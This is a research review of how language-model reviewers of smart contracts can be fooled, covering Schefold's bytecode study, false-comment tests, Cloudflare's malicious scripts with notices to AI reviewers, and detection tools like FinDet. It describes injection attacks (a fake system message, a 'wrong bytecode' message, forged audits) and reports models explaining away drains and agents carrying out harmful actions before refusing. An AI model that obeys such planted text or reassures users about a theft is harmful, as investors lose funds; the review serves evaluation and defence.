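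Judges can do much better on narrower questions. Peng and colleagues found that the models they used to grade vulnerability reports were 99.2 per cent accurate. Those judges only had to decide whether a report contained a known flaw, given a description of that flaw. Schefold also gave judges the ground truth and checked their answers against 50 labels from a human expert.

### Missing a drain and approving a contract

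A reviewer can miss a drain without calling the contract safe. It might warn that the owner has too much power, or describe a drain that doesn't exist. Schefold sorts answers about contracts with drains into four classes: the reviewer finds the drain, misses it, invents a different one, or finds it and explains it away. Answers about harmless contracts are either correct or false alarms.

Measured attack success depends heavily on whether detection or the risk rating is counted. On the deceptive contracts, models detected the drain in 21.0 per cent of runs, including runs in which they then explained it away. But they gave a risk rating of at least 3 out of 5 in 83.3 per cent of the answers with a readable rating. An investor who rejected everything rated 3 or higher would have avoided most of these contracts, so the detection rate does not mean that 79 per cent of runs ended in unsafe approval.

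However, models gave a rating of at least 3 to the vault with the forged audit in 69.2 per cent of answers and to its harmless counterpart in 69.3 per cent, so an investor couldn't have used the ratings to tell which vault would steal their money. The high ratings are therefore not evidence that the reviewers would protect anyone in practice.

The scoring rule should match the harm the test is about. For an investor, the attack succeeds if the reviewer calls a malicious contract safe. For a police investigator, it also succeeds if the reviewer gives only a vague warning that doesn't identify who could take the money. For a signing agent, the attack succeeds if the agent authorises the harmful transaction, even if it describes the risk correctly or apologises afterwards. Chen and colleagues found that some agents carried out harmful actions and then refused the request, so a judge that read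 only the final message would have scored those attacks as failures.

### Reviewers that flag everything

A reviewer that calls every contract malicious has a miss rate of zero, and no attack can make it approve one. It would score well on many benchmarks. Peng and colleagues note that their own test, like EVMbench's detection test, measures only recall, the share of known flaws that an agent finds, and doesn't penalise false alarms. OpenAI says it has no reliable way to tell whether an extra finding is a false alarm or a real flaw that the human auditors missed.

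Gulamov, in *CTFBench*, proposes measuring both sides. Each contract in one set contains exactly one deliberately inserted flaw, and the contracts in a second set are meant to contain none. The two measures are:

- Vulnerability Detection Rate (VDR) = inserted flaws found ÷ inserted flaws
- Overreporting Index (OI) = false alarms on the flawless contracts ÷ lines of code in those contracts

An LLM judge reads each report three times, and Gulamov averages the results. Suppose one reviewer finds 48 of 50 flaws but raises 60 false alarms in 3,000 lines of flawless code. Its VDR is 0.96 and its OI is 0.02, which means ten false alarms in a typical 500-line contract. Another reviewer finds only ten of the 50 flaws and raises three false alarms in the same flawless code, for a VDR of 0.20 and an OI of 0.001. Gulamov calls the first "diligent but noisy" and the second "conservative". The noisy reviewer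 could be useful if an expert checks its warnings, but a clean report from the conservative one is very weak evidence that a contract is safe.

CTFBench uses vulnerable contracts rather than malicious ones, so it doesn't directly test whether a reviewer notices code that drains funds or resists a forged audit. A tester could adapt it by running both the vulnerable and flawless sets with and without adversarial text. The flawless set must contain no vulnerabilities, which is hard to guarantee. OI can't replace the false alarm rate because it counts alarms per line of code, while the false alarm rate counts contracts.

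False alarms matter especially when malicious contracts are rare. If ten of 1,000 contracts are malicious, a reviewer that flags 80 per cent of the malicious ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones would correctly flag eight contracts and wrongly flag 99. Users would soon learn to ignore its warnings, which also helps an attacker.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is the same for every system, which makes comparison easy. An adaptive attack changes in response to how the target behaves, as a real attacker's would. When CAISI tested an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the test's tasks to develop attacks specifically for this model, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81 per cent of cases.

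Holding tasks back matters because an attack might otherwise only exploit quirks of the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. The model is old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but the gap is good evidence that a low score on a fixed test can reflect familiarity with old attacks.

Some tests build a fixed benchmark from attacks that were revised after they failed. Chen and colleagues used a program to make these revisions, and they saved the successful attacks as a benchmark. They tuned the attacks on a stand-in agent, so the benchmark may understate what an attacker could achieve by tuning them on the actual target. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, regards competitions in which people attack real models as a key way to keep tests up to date.

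The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill, time and number of attempts, so a tester should report all three. If the attacker uses the LLM judge's score as feedback, the attack may get better at fooling the judge instead of the target. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, optimising the attacks did not consistently lead human labellers to rate the answers as more harmful.

### Many runs on few contracts

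Repeated runs on the same contract show how consistent a model is on that contract, but give little information about its behavior on other contracts. If a test has n contracts and m runs of each, the variance of the average result is roughly B/n + W/(nm), where B is the variance between contracts and W is the variance between runs of the same contract. Extra runs shrink only the second term, so with 13 contracts the variance stays above roughly B/13 no matter how many runs are added.

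Schefold's study has 8,528 usable answers but only 13 contracts. Detection was 20 percentage points lower on the deceptive contracts than on contracts with undisguised drains (95 per cent confidence interval 17.2 to 22.8 points). That interval applies only to the contracts tested. When Schefold treated them as a sample from a larger population, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11), because only two contracts had undisguised drains. The study is therefore strong evidence about the contracts it tested but weaker evidence about deceptive contracts in general.

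Small samples are also a problem when no attack succeeds. If a reviewer's true ASR is 5 per cent, there is about an 8 per cent chance that 50 independent attempts will all fail. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a tester needs 299 attempts to be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one successful attack when the true rate is 1 per cent.

Kaur, of the security company APIsec, also shows that a better choice of attack can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time against weak reviewers and 10 per cent of the time against robust ones. A robust reviewer is then nine times as likely as a weak one to resist an attempt, so one failure makes the odds that the reviewer is robust nine times higher. But if the attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time against both, a failure doesn't help to tell them apart. Testers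 should therefore try an attack on a system known to be weak and one known to be robust before they interpret its failure on a new one.

### Contamination by training data

A model trained on a contract's audit report may reproduce the answer from that report. Peng and colleagues estimate that about 36 of the 40 code repositories in EVMbench date from before August 2025, while the models they tested came out between September 2025 and February 2026. They therefore collected 22 cases of real theft that happened after all of these models were released.

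It's hard to tell from the results how much memorization helped the models. The best detection score was 47.5 per cent on the older flaws and 65 per cent on the new thefts, whereas contamination alone would have produced a higher score on the older flaws. But the two sets aren't equally difficult, because each new case has only one flaw to find, and that flaw had already led to a theft. A better test would compare old and new contracts matched for size and type of flaw.

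Agents can also look up answers during the test. CAISI found that GPT-5 solved some tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, by finding published solutions online. EVMbench prevents this by cutting off internet access, but a model can still use answers it learned in training. Contracts written for a test avoid both problems until someone publishes them, so testers should keep some of them private.

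### Weighting by money

An ordinary attack success rate (ASR) gives a vault with $100 the same weight as one with $100 million. A money-weighted ASR divides the money at stake in the successful attacks by the money at stake in all attacked cases. For detection, EVMbench similarly counts both the number of flaws found and the audit rewards attached to them. Studies of exploit-writing models sometimes report the simulated revenue directly.

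Suppose nine vaults hold $10,000 each and a tenth holds $910,000. An attack that gets only the largest vault approved has an ordinary ASR of 10 per cent and a money-weighted ASR of 91 per cent. If it gets only the other nine approved, the figures are 90 per cent and 9 per cent. The weighted figure is closer to the users' losses, but it depends almost entirely on one verdict, which another run might change. A tester should report both figures and say how much the largest case contributes.

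## Experiments on reviewers that see only bytecode

More than 99 per cent of the contracts on Ethereum have no published source code, according to *SCDBench* (Qin, Song and Gervais, 2026), so a language model asked to review one usually sees only its bytecode. Schefold's *The Deception Delta*, published in the proceedings of a November 2026 security conference, is the main test of whether a malicious author can mislead such a reviewer. Models found the code that drains funds in 41.0 per cent of runs when it was not disguised and in 21.0 per cent when it was. The drop is well supported for the contracts Schefold tested, but much of it seems to come from how hard bytecode is to read, because nearly all the failures disappeared in a smaller test where the models got the source code.

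### The task and the controls

Schefold tested 22 models from seven providers, all available in early 2026. Each model received a contract's bytecode as one long string of hexadecimal digits and wrote a single assessment with a risk rating from 1 to 5. The models had no source code, decompiler, transaction history or access to the values in the contract's storage. Schefold planned 8,580 runs, testing each model on 13 contracts with six prompts and repeating each combination five times. Of these, 36 never finished and 16 ended in refusals, leaving 8,528.

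Bytecode still contains some readable text, such as error messages, because compilation keeps whatever the program may need when it runs. A contract's author can also add more text.

Two of the four controls contain a drain. The "honest vault" has an owner-only drain and descriptive text. The "silent vault" has the same drain but generic error messages. The other two controls are a harmless token and a harmless vault that resembles one of the deceptive contracts. Models found the drain in 49.8 per cent of runs on the honest vault and 32.1 per cent on the silent one. Since the drain is identical, the 17.7-percentage-point gap shows how much the models relied on wording. A thief has no reason to label a drain honestly, so the silent vault may be the fairer baseline for an undisguised malicious contract. Deception lowered detection by about 11 points against that baseline, instead of 20.

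### Three ways to hide a drain

The nine deceptive contracts fall into three families. String-based deception adds text that misrepresents what the drain does. Injection adds text intended to change the reviewer's task or assert authority over its verdict. Structural deception hides the drain's mechanism in the code, so the reviewer has to follow values through several steps to find it.

Detection again includes answers that explain the drain away. The last column of the table leaves them out.

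| How the contract hides its drain | Family | Drain detected | Detected and not called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged audit, plus a five-step call chain | String-based | 49.4% | 18% |
| Metadata that denies the drain | String-based | 26.1% | 25% |
| Fake system message | Injection | 30.1% | 30% |
| Message about pasting the wrong bytecode | Injection | 28.4% | 28% |
| Recipient and function read from storage | Structural | 24.2% | 22% |
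| Scrambled function selector, smaller contract | Structural | 14.7% | 14% |
| More than 30 harmless functions around the drain | Structural | 10.6% | 8% |
| Five-step call chain | Structural | 3.5% | 3% |
| Scrambled function selector, larger contract | Structural | 2.3% | 2% |

Average detection was 37.7 per cent for string-based deception, 29.3 per cent for injection and 11.1 per cent for structural deception. Leaving out the answers that excused the drain lowers the string-based figure to about 21 per cent, below injection, but structural deception is still the most effective. Schefold's explanation is that models rely on the few readable words in bytecode, and structural deception gives them none. Contract size had almost no correlation with detection across the nine contracts, and models found the drain more often in the largest contract than in the much smaller one with only a call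 chain.

The averages also combine models with very different detection rates. Claude Opus with extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering, detected 75.6 per cent of the deceptive drains. Only five of the 22 model configurations, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, exceeded 50 per cent, and most stayed below 15 per cent. Llama 4 Scout scored zero because about 99 per cent of its answers were generic text that didn't engage with the code, not because it was deceived. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.2's detection rate from 30.7 to 51.5 per cent but made almost no difference to Claude Opus or Claude Sonnet. On the two hardest contracts, no model detected the drain in more than 18 per cent of runs.

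### Injected text and the guard instruction

Most of the deceptive contracts have a different drain from the controls, so a lower score could just mean that the drain is harder to find. The two injection contracts avoid this problem because they share the honest vault's drain. Detection fell from 49.8 per cent on the honest vault to 30.1 per cent with the fake system message and 28.4 per cent with the message about pasting the wrong bytecode.

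That is a drop of about 20 points, though the mechanism in the code is the same. But the silent vault, which also has this mechanism and contains no injected text, scored 32.1 per cent. Adding an injection lowered the score about as much as removing the helpful wording did. The injected text may have worked mostly by distracting models from useful words, rather than by persuading them to obey it.

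Of 656 answers that missed the drain in an injection contract, 292 (44.5 per cent) quoted the injected text or identified it as an injection. For Claude Haiku, Grok 4, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, the share was between 74 and 95 per cent. Schefold concludes that dealing with the text diverts the model from analysing the code. This is plausible, but the count can't establish it, because some of these models would have missed the drain anyway. Gemini Pro, for example, found only 5.9 per cent of the drains across all the deceptive contracts. A stronger test would be to replace the injection with irrelevant text of the same length and check whether detection recovers.

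Two of the six prompts included a guard instruction, and Schefold measured its effect by comparing each with an otherwise identical prompt that lacked it. The instruction barely changed detection on the deceptive contracts, which fell by 0.1 points when the prompt cast the model as a forensic investigator and rose by 1.2 points when the wording was neutral. Detection on the two injection contracts didn't improve. This makes sense if the models' main difficulty was finding the drain, since a model can ignore the injected text and still not understand the code.

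When Schefold added the guard, some models' results rose by as much as 12.7 points and others fell by as much as 13.3, which he takes as a sign that guards can destabilise a model. But each comparison rests on about 45 answers per prompt, so a change of 13 points is about six answers. Among 22 models, a few changes of that size could easily be chance. The lack of an average benefit is the more reliable result.

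Other changes to the prompt made little more difference. Average detection ranged from 19.4 to 22.6 per cent across the six prompts, and from 9.5 to 13.0 per cent on the structural contracts. A prompt with a checklist of specific questions did best on the five-step call chain, at 10.2 per cent, against at most 4.6 per cent for the others. But on the forged-audit contract, the checklist also produced 45 answers that described a drain that doesn't exist, compared with two to nine for each of the other prompts. The model apparently gives a concrete answer when a question demands one, whether or not it has found anything.

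Injected text can also stop a review. Grok 4 refused 43.3 per cent of the requests to analyse the contract containing the message about pasting the wrong bytecode. A refusal doesn't help an investigator, but it is better than false reassurance.

### When the reviewer finds the drain and excuses it

The forged-audit contract had the highest detection rate of the nine, and also the most misleading answers. It hides its drain in a five-step call chain, like the contract on which models succeeded only 3.5 per cent of the time, but its bytecode also contains invented audit documentation that describes the drain in words. With this text, detection rose to 49.4 per cent.

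The forgery explained the drain mechanism to models that would otherwise have missed it, but also gave them a reason to excuse it. In 62.9 per cent of the detections, the model rationalized the drain as benign. Schefold quotes two answers that both describe the contract setting everyone's balance to zero and sending the whole vault to another address. One gave the highest risk rating, 5, while the other gave a 2 because the documentation said that new deposits would refill the balances and the audit reference looked consistent with a legitimate project.

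Even with the rationalized answers removed, the forged audit raised detection from about 3 to 18 per cent. Almost all of this gain came from strong models. Claude Opus without extended reasoning improved by 90 percentage points, but only one model other than Anthropic's and GPT-5.2 gained more than 3.3. For most of the weaker models, the forgery therefore added false reassurance and almost no correct warnings. The contract also had the lowest share of warnings (ratings of 3 or higher) among the nine contracts.

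When a model rationalizes a drain, it gives the investigator a reason to close the case, while a missed drain leaves them without an answer. The model's report shows that it looked at the right function, which makes its conclusion more credible. Six language models judged a sample of 50 answers before learning the truth, and they scored rationalized answers as more convincing than plain misses, at 3.36 against 2.96 on a four-point scale. The sample is small and the judges weren't people, but the result is in the expected direction.

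Deleting the audit text wouldn't fully solve the problem, because models also gave too much weight to other signs of legitimacy, despite having the facts they needed. On the contract that reads its recipient from storage, some models excused the drain because they found no function for changing the recipient. On the padded contract, some treated its complexity as evidence of a well-built project. Rationalized answers used "transparent" 19.7 times as often as correct answers that gave the highest risk rating, and "disclosed" 5.6 times as often.

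Rationalization clearly occurs, but the 62.9 per cent estimate of its frequency depends on a second judge whose reliability Schefold measured on seven examples. The main judge, DeepSeek Reasoner, labelled 84 of the 660 answers on the forged-audit contract as rationalized. The second judge, Gemini Flash, added 121 that the first had classified as misses. Schefold let Gemini overrule the main judge on this point because it had recognised six of the seven rationalized answers in a human-labelled sample. Without Gemini's additions, the rationalized share of detections would be 84 of 205, or 41 per cent.

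### How firm the 20-point gap is

The same judges produced the main detection figures. The main judge agreed with a human expert on 35 of 50 answers, with a kappa of 0.63 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Schefold had deliberately filled the sample with answers on which the judges disagreed, so accuracy is probably higher across all answers. But the judges agreed least on the two hardest contracts, and a simple majority vote would have given a gap of 28.0 points instead of 20.0. Only one person labelled the sample. A separate language model using the same rules matched 49 of the 50 labels, which suggests that the rules are clear but does not show that they are right.

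Two other measures don't use the judges. Answers mentioned the four-byte selector of the function that triggers the drain 51.9 per cent of the time on the drain controls and 40.5 per cent on the deceptive contracts. The share of answers with a warning fell only from 89.8 to 83.3 per cent. Both measures moved in the same direction as detection, so the judges didn't create the effect.

A warning was weak evidence of a drain, since 69.3 per cent of answers about the harmless vault also contained a warning. Only 6.8 per cent of answers about that vault claimed to have found a drain, so a claim that names a specific way to take the money is much more informative than the model's risk rating.

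The average also depends on the mix of contracts. Five of the nine deceptive contracts use structural deception, and a set with more injections and fewer call chains would have produced a smaller gap. The baseline is just as sensitive because it uses only two drain controls. One of the nine deceptive contracts, the one with false metadata, calls the token in a non-standard way, so its drain can't move ordinary ERC-20 tokens. A model that noticed this might have received no credit for it. Leaving that contract out changes the gap only slightly, to 20.6 points.

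Schefold built all the contracts himself because no labelled collection of deployed deceptive contracts exists. Similar techniques do appear in deployed contracts. In *Understanding and Characterizing Obfuscated Funds Transfers in Ethereum Smart Contracts*, Li and Duan (2025) built a tool that measures how heavily a contract's bytecode disguises its transfers, and used it in a study of 1.03 million Ethereum contracts. But Schefold's detection rates measure performance on a stress test, as he says, and can't be used to estimate how many real scams a model would miss.

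A more specific worry is that he designed the contracts against one model family. Claude Opus helped to write them and also served as the test target. When Opus caught a contract, Schefold built the next one without the clue it had used. He makes several arguments that this doesn't explain the results:

- The contracts also misled the 21 other models, although he hadn't tuned them for those models.
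- Claude Haiku, from the same family as Opus, detected only 18.5 per cent of the deceptive drains, so belonging to the family gave no general advantage.
- The gap is still 16.5 points without any models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Schefold also had Grok, a model from outside the Claude family, write two new contracts with drains. Twenty models reviewed them under one neutral prompt and detected the drains in 44 and 37 per cent of runs. Schefold points out that these rates fall within the range for his original deceptive contracts under the same conditions, but that range, 4 to 59 per cent, is so wide that almost any result would have fit. Both rates are well above the main study's 21.0 per cent average and close to the rate for its undisguised drains, though the comparison is rough because the new test used fewer models and a single prompt. The new contracts show that disguised drains from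 another source can also get past many models, but they are weak evidence that the 20-point gap would reappear with a different designer.

### The same contracts with source code

Giving the models source code changed the results most. Eight models reviewed eight of the contracts in both forms. They detected the drain in 100 of 240 runs (41.7 per cent) with bytecode and in 235 of 240 (97.9 per cent) with source. They found the drain in all 40 answers on the forged-audit contract, although they understated its severity in five, and raised one false alarm in 40 answers on the harmless vault.

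The forged audit was equally false in both versions; only the reviewer's ability to check it against the code changed. This strongly suggests that the deception in the main study succeeded mostly because the models couldn't read bytecode well enough. The 21.0 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about reviewers that can see the source.

This small follow-up used one prompt. The two contracts with scrambled selectors, one of them the hardest in the study, exist only as bytecode and have no clean Solidity equivalent, so a source-code test can't cover them. A malicious author can also choose not to publish the source. An investor can treat missing source code as a reason not to deposit, but a police investigator has to work with whatever is on the chain.

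### Decompilers, tools and newer models

A reviewer without the source might try to reconstruct it. Qin and colleagues gave newer models the bytecode of 600 real contracts and asked for working Solidity. They compared how the original and the reconstruction behaved when run on the same inputs. With one chance to repair code that didn't compile, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, reproduced 29.4 per cent of the functions, and 42 of the 600 contracts perfectly. GPT-5.3-Codex produced code that compiled for 90.3 per cent of the contracts, but only 28.0 per cent of the functions behaved like the originals.

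The 97.9 per cent from Schefold's source-code test therefore may not carry over to decompiled code, which can look finished and still behave differently from the contract. The decompilation test is stricter than a reviewer needs, since a function fails if it records the wrong event in the log, and a drain could still be obvious in such a function. However, a malicious author can make the task harder by choosing function names that aren't on any public list. The models had lists that match common selectors to likely function names. When Qin and colleagues withheld these lists for 60 contracts, the share of functions that GPT-5.3-Codex reproduced correctly fell from 31.2 to 15.5 per cent.

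The closest test of newer models with tools used vulnerable contracts, not malicious ones. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, gave three agents a decompiler, storage access and transaction tracing, and asked them to find the flaws in 341 contracts that attackers had exploited. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the complete cause.

| Model | With published source | Without it |
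|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 32.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT 5.5 | 28.2% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.4% | 7.3% |

Without the source, the agents gave roughly half to two-thirds fewer correct answers, even with the tools. Finding an accidental flaw is a different task from spotting code that lets an owner drain funds, and the low scores with source suggest that finding the flaw is harder. Still, the results cast doubt on whether a decompiler alone would close the gap Schefold found.

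The output of these tools can also contain the attacker's text. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested models that use such tools to analyse ordinary compiled programs. The models proposed a planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases when the program contained adversarial text, and in none of 40 when it was clean. Presenting the program's contents strictly as data reduced the 35 cases to 15.

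Santos-Grueiro also found that one false statement can look like several pieces of evidence when several tools report it. When the system combined reports from three tools, a check that counted supporting records accepted a false claim in all 32 cases. After the system grouped records from the same place in the program, the check accepted none of the false claims and still accepted all 32 true ones. The forged audit could cause the same problem for a contract reviewer if it appeared in a list of strings, the decompiled code and another model's summary. A reviewing system should count all three as one source, the contract's author.

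As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of Schefold's contracts with newer models or with tools. He excludes such systems from his conclusions, so it is unknown how well a current agent with a decompiler and a private copy of the chain would do. His contracts, prompts and answers are public, so the test is easy to run, but future models may have seen the answers in training.

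### Tracing where the money can go

Conventional security scanners are no substitute, since Slither and Mythril identified none of Schefold's drains. Each drain does harm by combining operations that are ordinary on their own. Schefold therefore recommends analysis that traces how a privileged party could take the funds, which would automate the outflow check from the vault example.

*Revealing Adversarial Smart Contracts through Semantic Interpretation and Uncertainty Estimation* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents FinDet, a system designed to work from bytecode alone. A conventional program, rather than a language model, first breaks the bytecode into conditions and actions and writes them out in fixed English phrases. It then builds a graph of how values move through the contract. The graph has starting points such as the caller's address, the payment sent with the call and the contract's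 own balance, and end points such as transfers, allowances and calls that run another contract's code. The program keeps only the paths that connect a starting point to an end point.

A language model receives summaries of the contract and these paths, and divides its confidence among four labels from "adversarial" to "benign". FinDet prompts the model six times, and four of the prompts include a hint towards one of the two extreme labels, to test whether the answer is stable. Each answer gets a weight of about 1/H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of the four confidence values pᵢ, which is higher when they are more even. An answer of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent gets about eight times the weight of one of 25 per cent each.

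Liu and colleagues tested FinDet on 455 attack contracts and 20,000 harmless ones, divided into repeated test sets. It caught 92.3 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of the harmless contracts, for an average accuracy of 93.7 per cent across the two groups. When the researchers gave the English descriptions directly to the model and asked for a verdict, it wrongly flagged 57 per cent of the harmless contracts. Translating the bytecode into readable text was therefore not enough, and most of the improvement came from the later steps.

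These results don't show that FinDet would catch Schefold's drains. Liu and colleagues look for contracts that attack other contracts, and they exclude rug pulls and other thefts by privileged users. They describe owner-only withdrawals as typical of harmless contracts, but a hidden drain would look the same. FinDet can also miss proxies whose harmful code sits at another address. It gives more weight to confident answers, so the weighting may not help against rationalization, where a model understands a mechanism but can still be confidently wrong about it.

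A version that detects hidden drains would have to treat the owner as a possible thief and check whether any path lets them take other people's deposits. *Zero-Shot Detection of Bytecode-Level Ponzi Contract Using LLM* (2026) comes closer to this. It combines graphs of fund flows with a language model to find Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money and so cheat the contract's own users. Schefold presents fund-flow analysis as a promising direction, but he didn't run either kind of system on his contracts.

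## Experiments on reviewers that see source code

When the models in Schefold's study had the source code, they found nearly every drain, even when they were also shown the forged audit, but that test covered only eight contracts. The larger studies of source review mostly use accidental flaws, and the ones that add misleading text use languages other than Solidity. These studies suggest that a fixed false comment rarely stops a reviewer from finding a visible flaw in a short program. Reviewers have more trouble with uninformative names, very long files and attackers who can revise their text.

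### Contract review from 2023 to 2026

*Do you still need a manual smart contract audit?* (David, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of language models as contract auditors. The researchers collected 52 contracts that attackers had exploited, causing losses of about $956 million. The contracts came from decentralised finance (DeFi), which offers services such as lending and trading through smart contracts. The researchers put 38 yes-or-no questions about each contract, one for each type of flaw, to GPT-4 and an early version of Claude.

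GPT-4 found 32 of the contracts' 73 known flaws and Claude found 26, an average of 40 per cent. Together they also raised 1,318 false alarms, about 23 for every correct warning. Random answers would have found about 37 of the flaws, so the models did better than guessing only in raising fewer false alarms. Some of those alarms may have been real flaws that nobody had reported, but an auditor would still have had to check them all.

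By March 2026, the best agent in the tests by Peng and colleagues found 47.5 per cent of the flaws in EVMbench. The 2023 models had scored 40 per cent on a much easier task, in which they only had to answer "yes" to the right question. The 2026 agents had to search a whole code repository and describe the particular flaw, so guessing would have scored close to zero. Neither EVMbench nor Peng and colleagues counted false alarms, so it's unclear how much that problem has improved. Stronger models have come out since.

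Of the 22 real thefts that Peng and colleagues collected, all or nearly all of the agents found the flaw in six, where it was typically a clear mistake in a single function. No agent found the flaw in four others, and only one of eight did in a further five. The hard cases usually involved several contracts, or assumptions about how one project could trust another. In one EVMbench repository, Claude Opus 4.6 explicitly described a component as secure when it contained a serious flaw, even though no attacker was trying to mislead it.

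OpenAI also observed that agents sometimes stop after finding one problem. A detailed report of one real flaw is therefore no evidence that the agent examined the rest of the code.

### When names give the answer away

*Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how wording affects Solidity review. It used 88 pairs of short, nearly identical contracts, only one of which had a particular flaw. The name of the file or the affected function often identified the flaw, so the researchers made a second set with renamed contracts, functions, parameters and variables. They gave both sets to 15 models.

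The researchers' main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed contracts that a model flags for the right flaw and the share of flawless contracts that it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The table averages the published counts over 18 set-ups. Three of the models account for two set-ups each, because the researchers ran them both on their own computer and through an online service.

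| Names and prompt | Flaws found | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 52% | 29% | 0.62 |
| Renamed | 31% | 23% | 0.54 |
| Renamed, step-by-step prompt | 23% | 16% | 0.53 |
| Renamed, with a Slither report | 38% | 24% | 0.57 |
| Renamed, Slither report and step-by-step prompt | 29% | 14% | 0.58 |

Renaming removed two-thirds of the models' advantage over guessing, and every model found fewer flaws. Renaming didn't change what the code did, so the models had been relying heavily on the names. Schefold saw a similar drop on bytecode when he replaced a vault's descriptive error messages with generic ones.

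This experiment removed helpful words but added no misleading ones. An attacker wouldn't name a function after the theft it performs, so the lower figure is the better guide to how these models would do on a malicious contract. A reassuring name might lower detection further, but Susan and colleagues didn't test that or measure the effect of comments separately. They also left out the most expensive models, and some of the flaws they tested, such as wasteful use of network fees, wouldn't cause depositors to lose their deposits.

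The step-by-step prompt led the models to raise fewer false alarms but also to find fewer flaws, and it did not make them more accurate overall. This is weak evidence against reasoning itself, because the prompt also told the models to report only realistic threats and to concentrate on deep logical errors that conventional tools miss, while many of the test flaws were simple or minor. One model, GPT Oss 120b, also returned 136 invalid answers under this prompt, compared with 53 before, which probably explains much of its fall from 26 to 7 per cent.

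Giving the models a report from Slither, the conventional scanner, raised balanced accuracy by 0.03 to 0.04, but the models also repeated its findings far more often. For one Qwen model, the number of findings that matched Slither's rose by 354 per cent. Asking models to disprove the report didn't reliably prevent this, and Susan and colleagues describe models using the extra reasoning to justify Slither's findings. Slither is often right, so more agreement isn't always a mistake. But it found none of Schefold's drains, and a model that relies on the scanner may take an empty report as a sign that a malicious contract is safe.

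### False comments in Python, JavaScript and Java

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) directly tested how false comments affect reviewers. Thornton wrote 100 programs (50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java), each with one flaw and most 15 to 60 lines long. Thornton varied only the comments, using eight conditions that ranged from no comments or accurate comments to false claims that a security team had already approved the code. Eight models produced 9,366 reviews.

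Without comments, the five commercial models found 89 to 96 per cent of the flaws and the three open-source models found 53 to 72 per cent. The main adversarial comments changed each model's rate by about five percentage points or less, and some rates rose. None of the changes was statistically significant. In 773 comparisons across all eight models, the models found 48 flaws only without comments and 53 only when the false comments were present.

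A test on 100 programs can't rule out a small effect. If the comments made a model miss five more flaws and find no new ones, the p-value would be about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The nearly equal totals are more convincing than any single model's result, but the models' results aren't fully independent because they all reviewed the same programs.

Many individual verdicts changed in ways the averages don't show. With comments added, Llama 3.3 missed 12 of the 72 flaws it had found without them, an attack success rate of 17 per cent, but it also found 11 flaws it had missed. Thornton ran each combination only once, so it's impossible to tell how many verdicts would have changed in a second run without comments. Three models missed a flaw in the access rules of one Java program when it contained the same false comment. An attacker who needs only one bad program approved would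 care more about that case than about the average.

More elaborate comments, such as forged review records or false arguments that cited real security standards, did no better than the simple ones. Thornton tested the elaborate comments on only 30 programs, which were easier than the rest. Three of the commercial models had found every flaw in these programs without comments, so their results could not improve. Thornton therefore attributes most of the apparent improvement under the elaborate comments to the choice of programs.

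The scoring may also have hidden some failures. Thornton counted a flaw as found if the review contained any of a list of keywords, so a reviewer that described the flaw and then excused it could have received credit. In a hand check of 14 reviews of programs with the elaborate comments, one had only repeated the comment. That suggests the problem is small, but 14 reviews are too few to be sure. Thornton didn't measure false alarms.

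### Safety notices and very large files

Attackers have already tried to persuade automated reviewers to approve their code. In March 2026, Cloudflare (2026), which hosts customers' scripts on its network, found a script containing thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers, in several languages, stating that the code was legitimate. Its researchers then added similar notices to 100 scripts that the company had confirmed to be malicious or abusive, mostly phishing pages and tools for disguising internet traffic. They tested seven unnamed models.

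Twenty notices cut one model's detection rate from 90 to 67 per cent. The average across the seven models fell only from 68 to 67 per cent, because most of the others detected at least as many malicious scripts as before. With 1,000 notices the average rose to 75 per cent, and one model's rate rose from 65 to 91 per cent. Models often treated the notices as a sign of fraud.

That suspicion is reasonable, since an honest developer has little reason to reassure a reviewer 1,000 times. But Cloudflare tested no harmless scripts, so the test can't show whether the models became better at recognising malicious code or flagged any script with strange comments.

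File size mattered far more than the notices:

| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected without notices | Detected with 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

File size mostly explains why the notices seemed to work when comments made up less than 1 per cent of a file, a result that Cloudflare emphasises. Average detection in those files was 53 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the original scripts. A few notices make up such a small share only if the file is large, and the models missed most of the largest files anyway. Among scripts of similar size, 20 notices changed detection by about seven percentage points at most, and sometimes raised it.

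Cloudflare attributes the misses in large files to harmless library code, which either pushed the malicious part out of the model's input or drew the model's attention away from it. The figures don't separate these causes. No model could take in more than 2.8 MB, so none read a complete script of over 3 MB. The researchers had to shorten 47 scripts to fit, and may have cut out the malicious code in some of them. A larger input limit would fix that problem, but it wouldn't necessarily help a model that overlooked malicious code in its input.

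### Why the results differ

The Solidity studies here cover unaided detection, names and scanner reports, and only Schefold's small test added false claims to the source. The large-scale evidence on false comments comes from Thornton's programs and Cloudflare's scripts, and for several reasons it may not apply directly to contracts.

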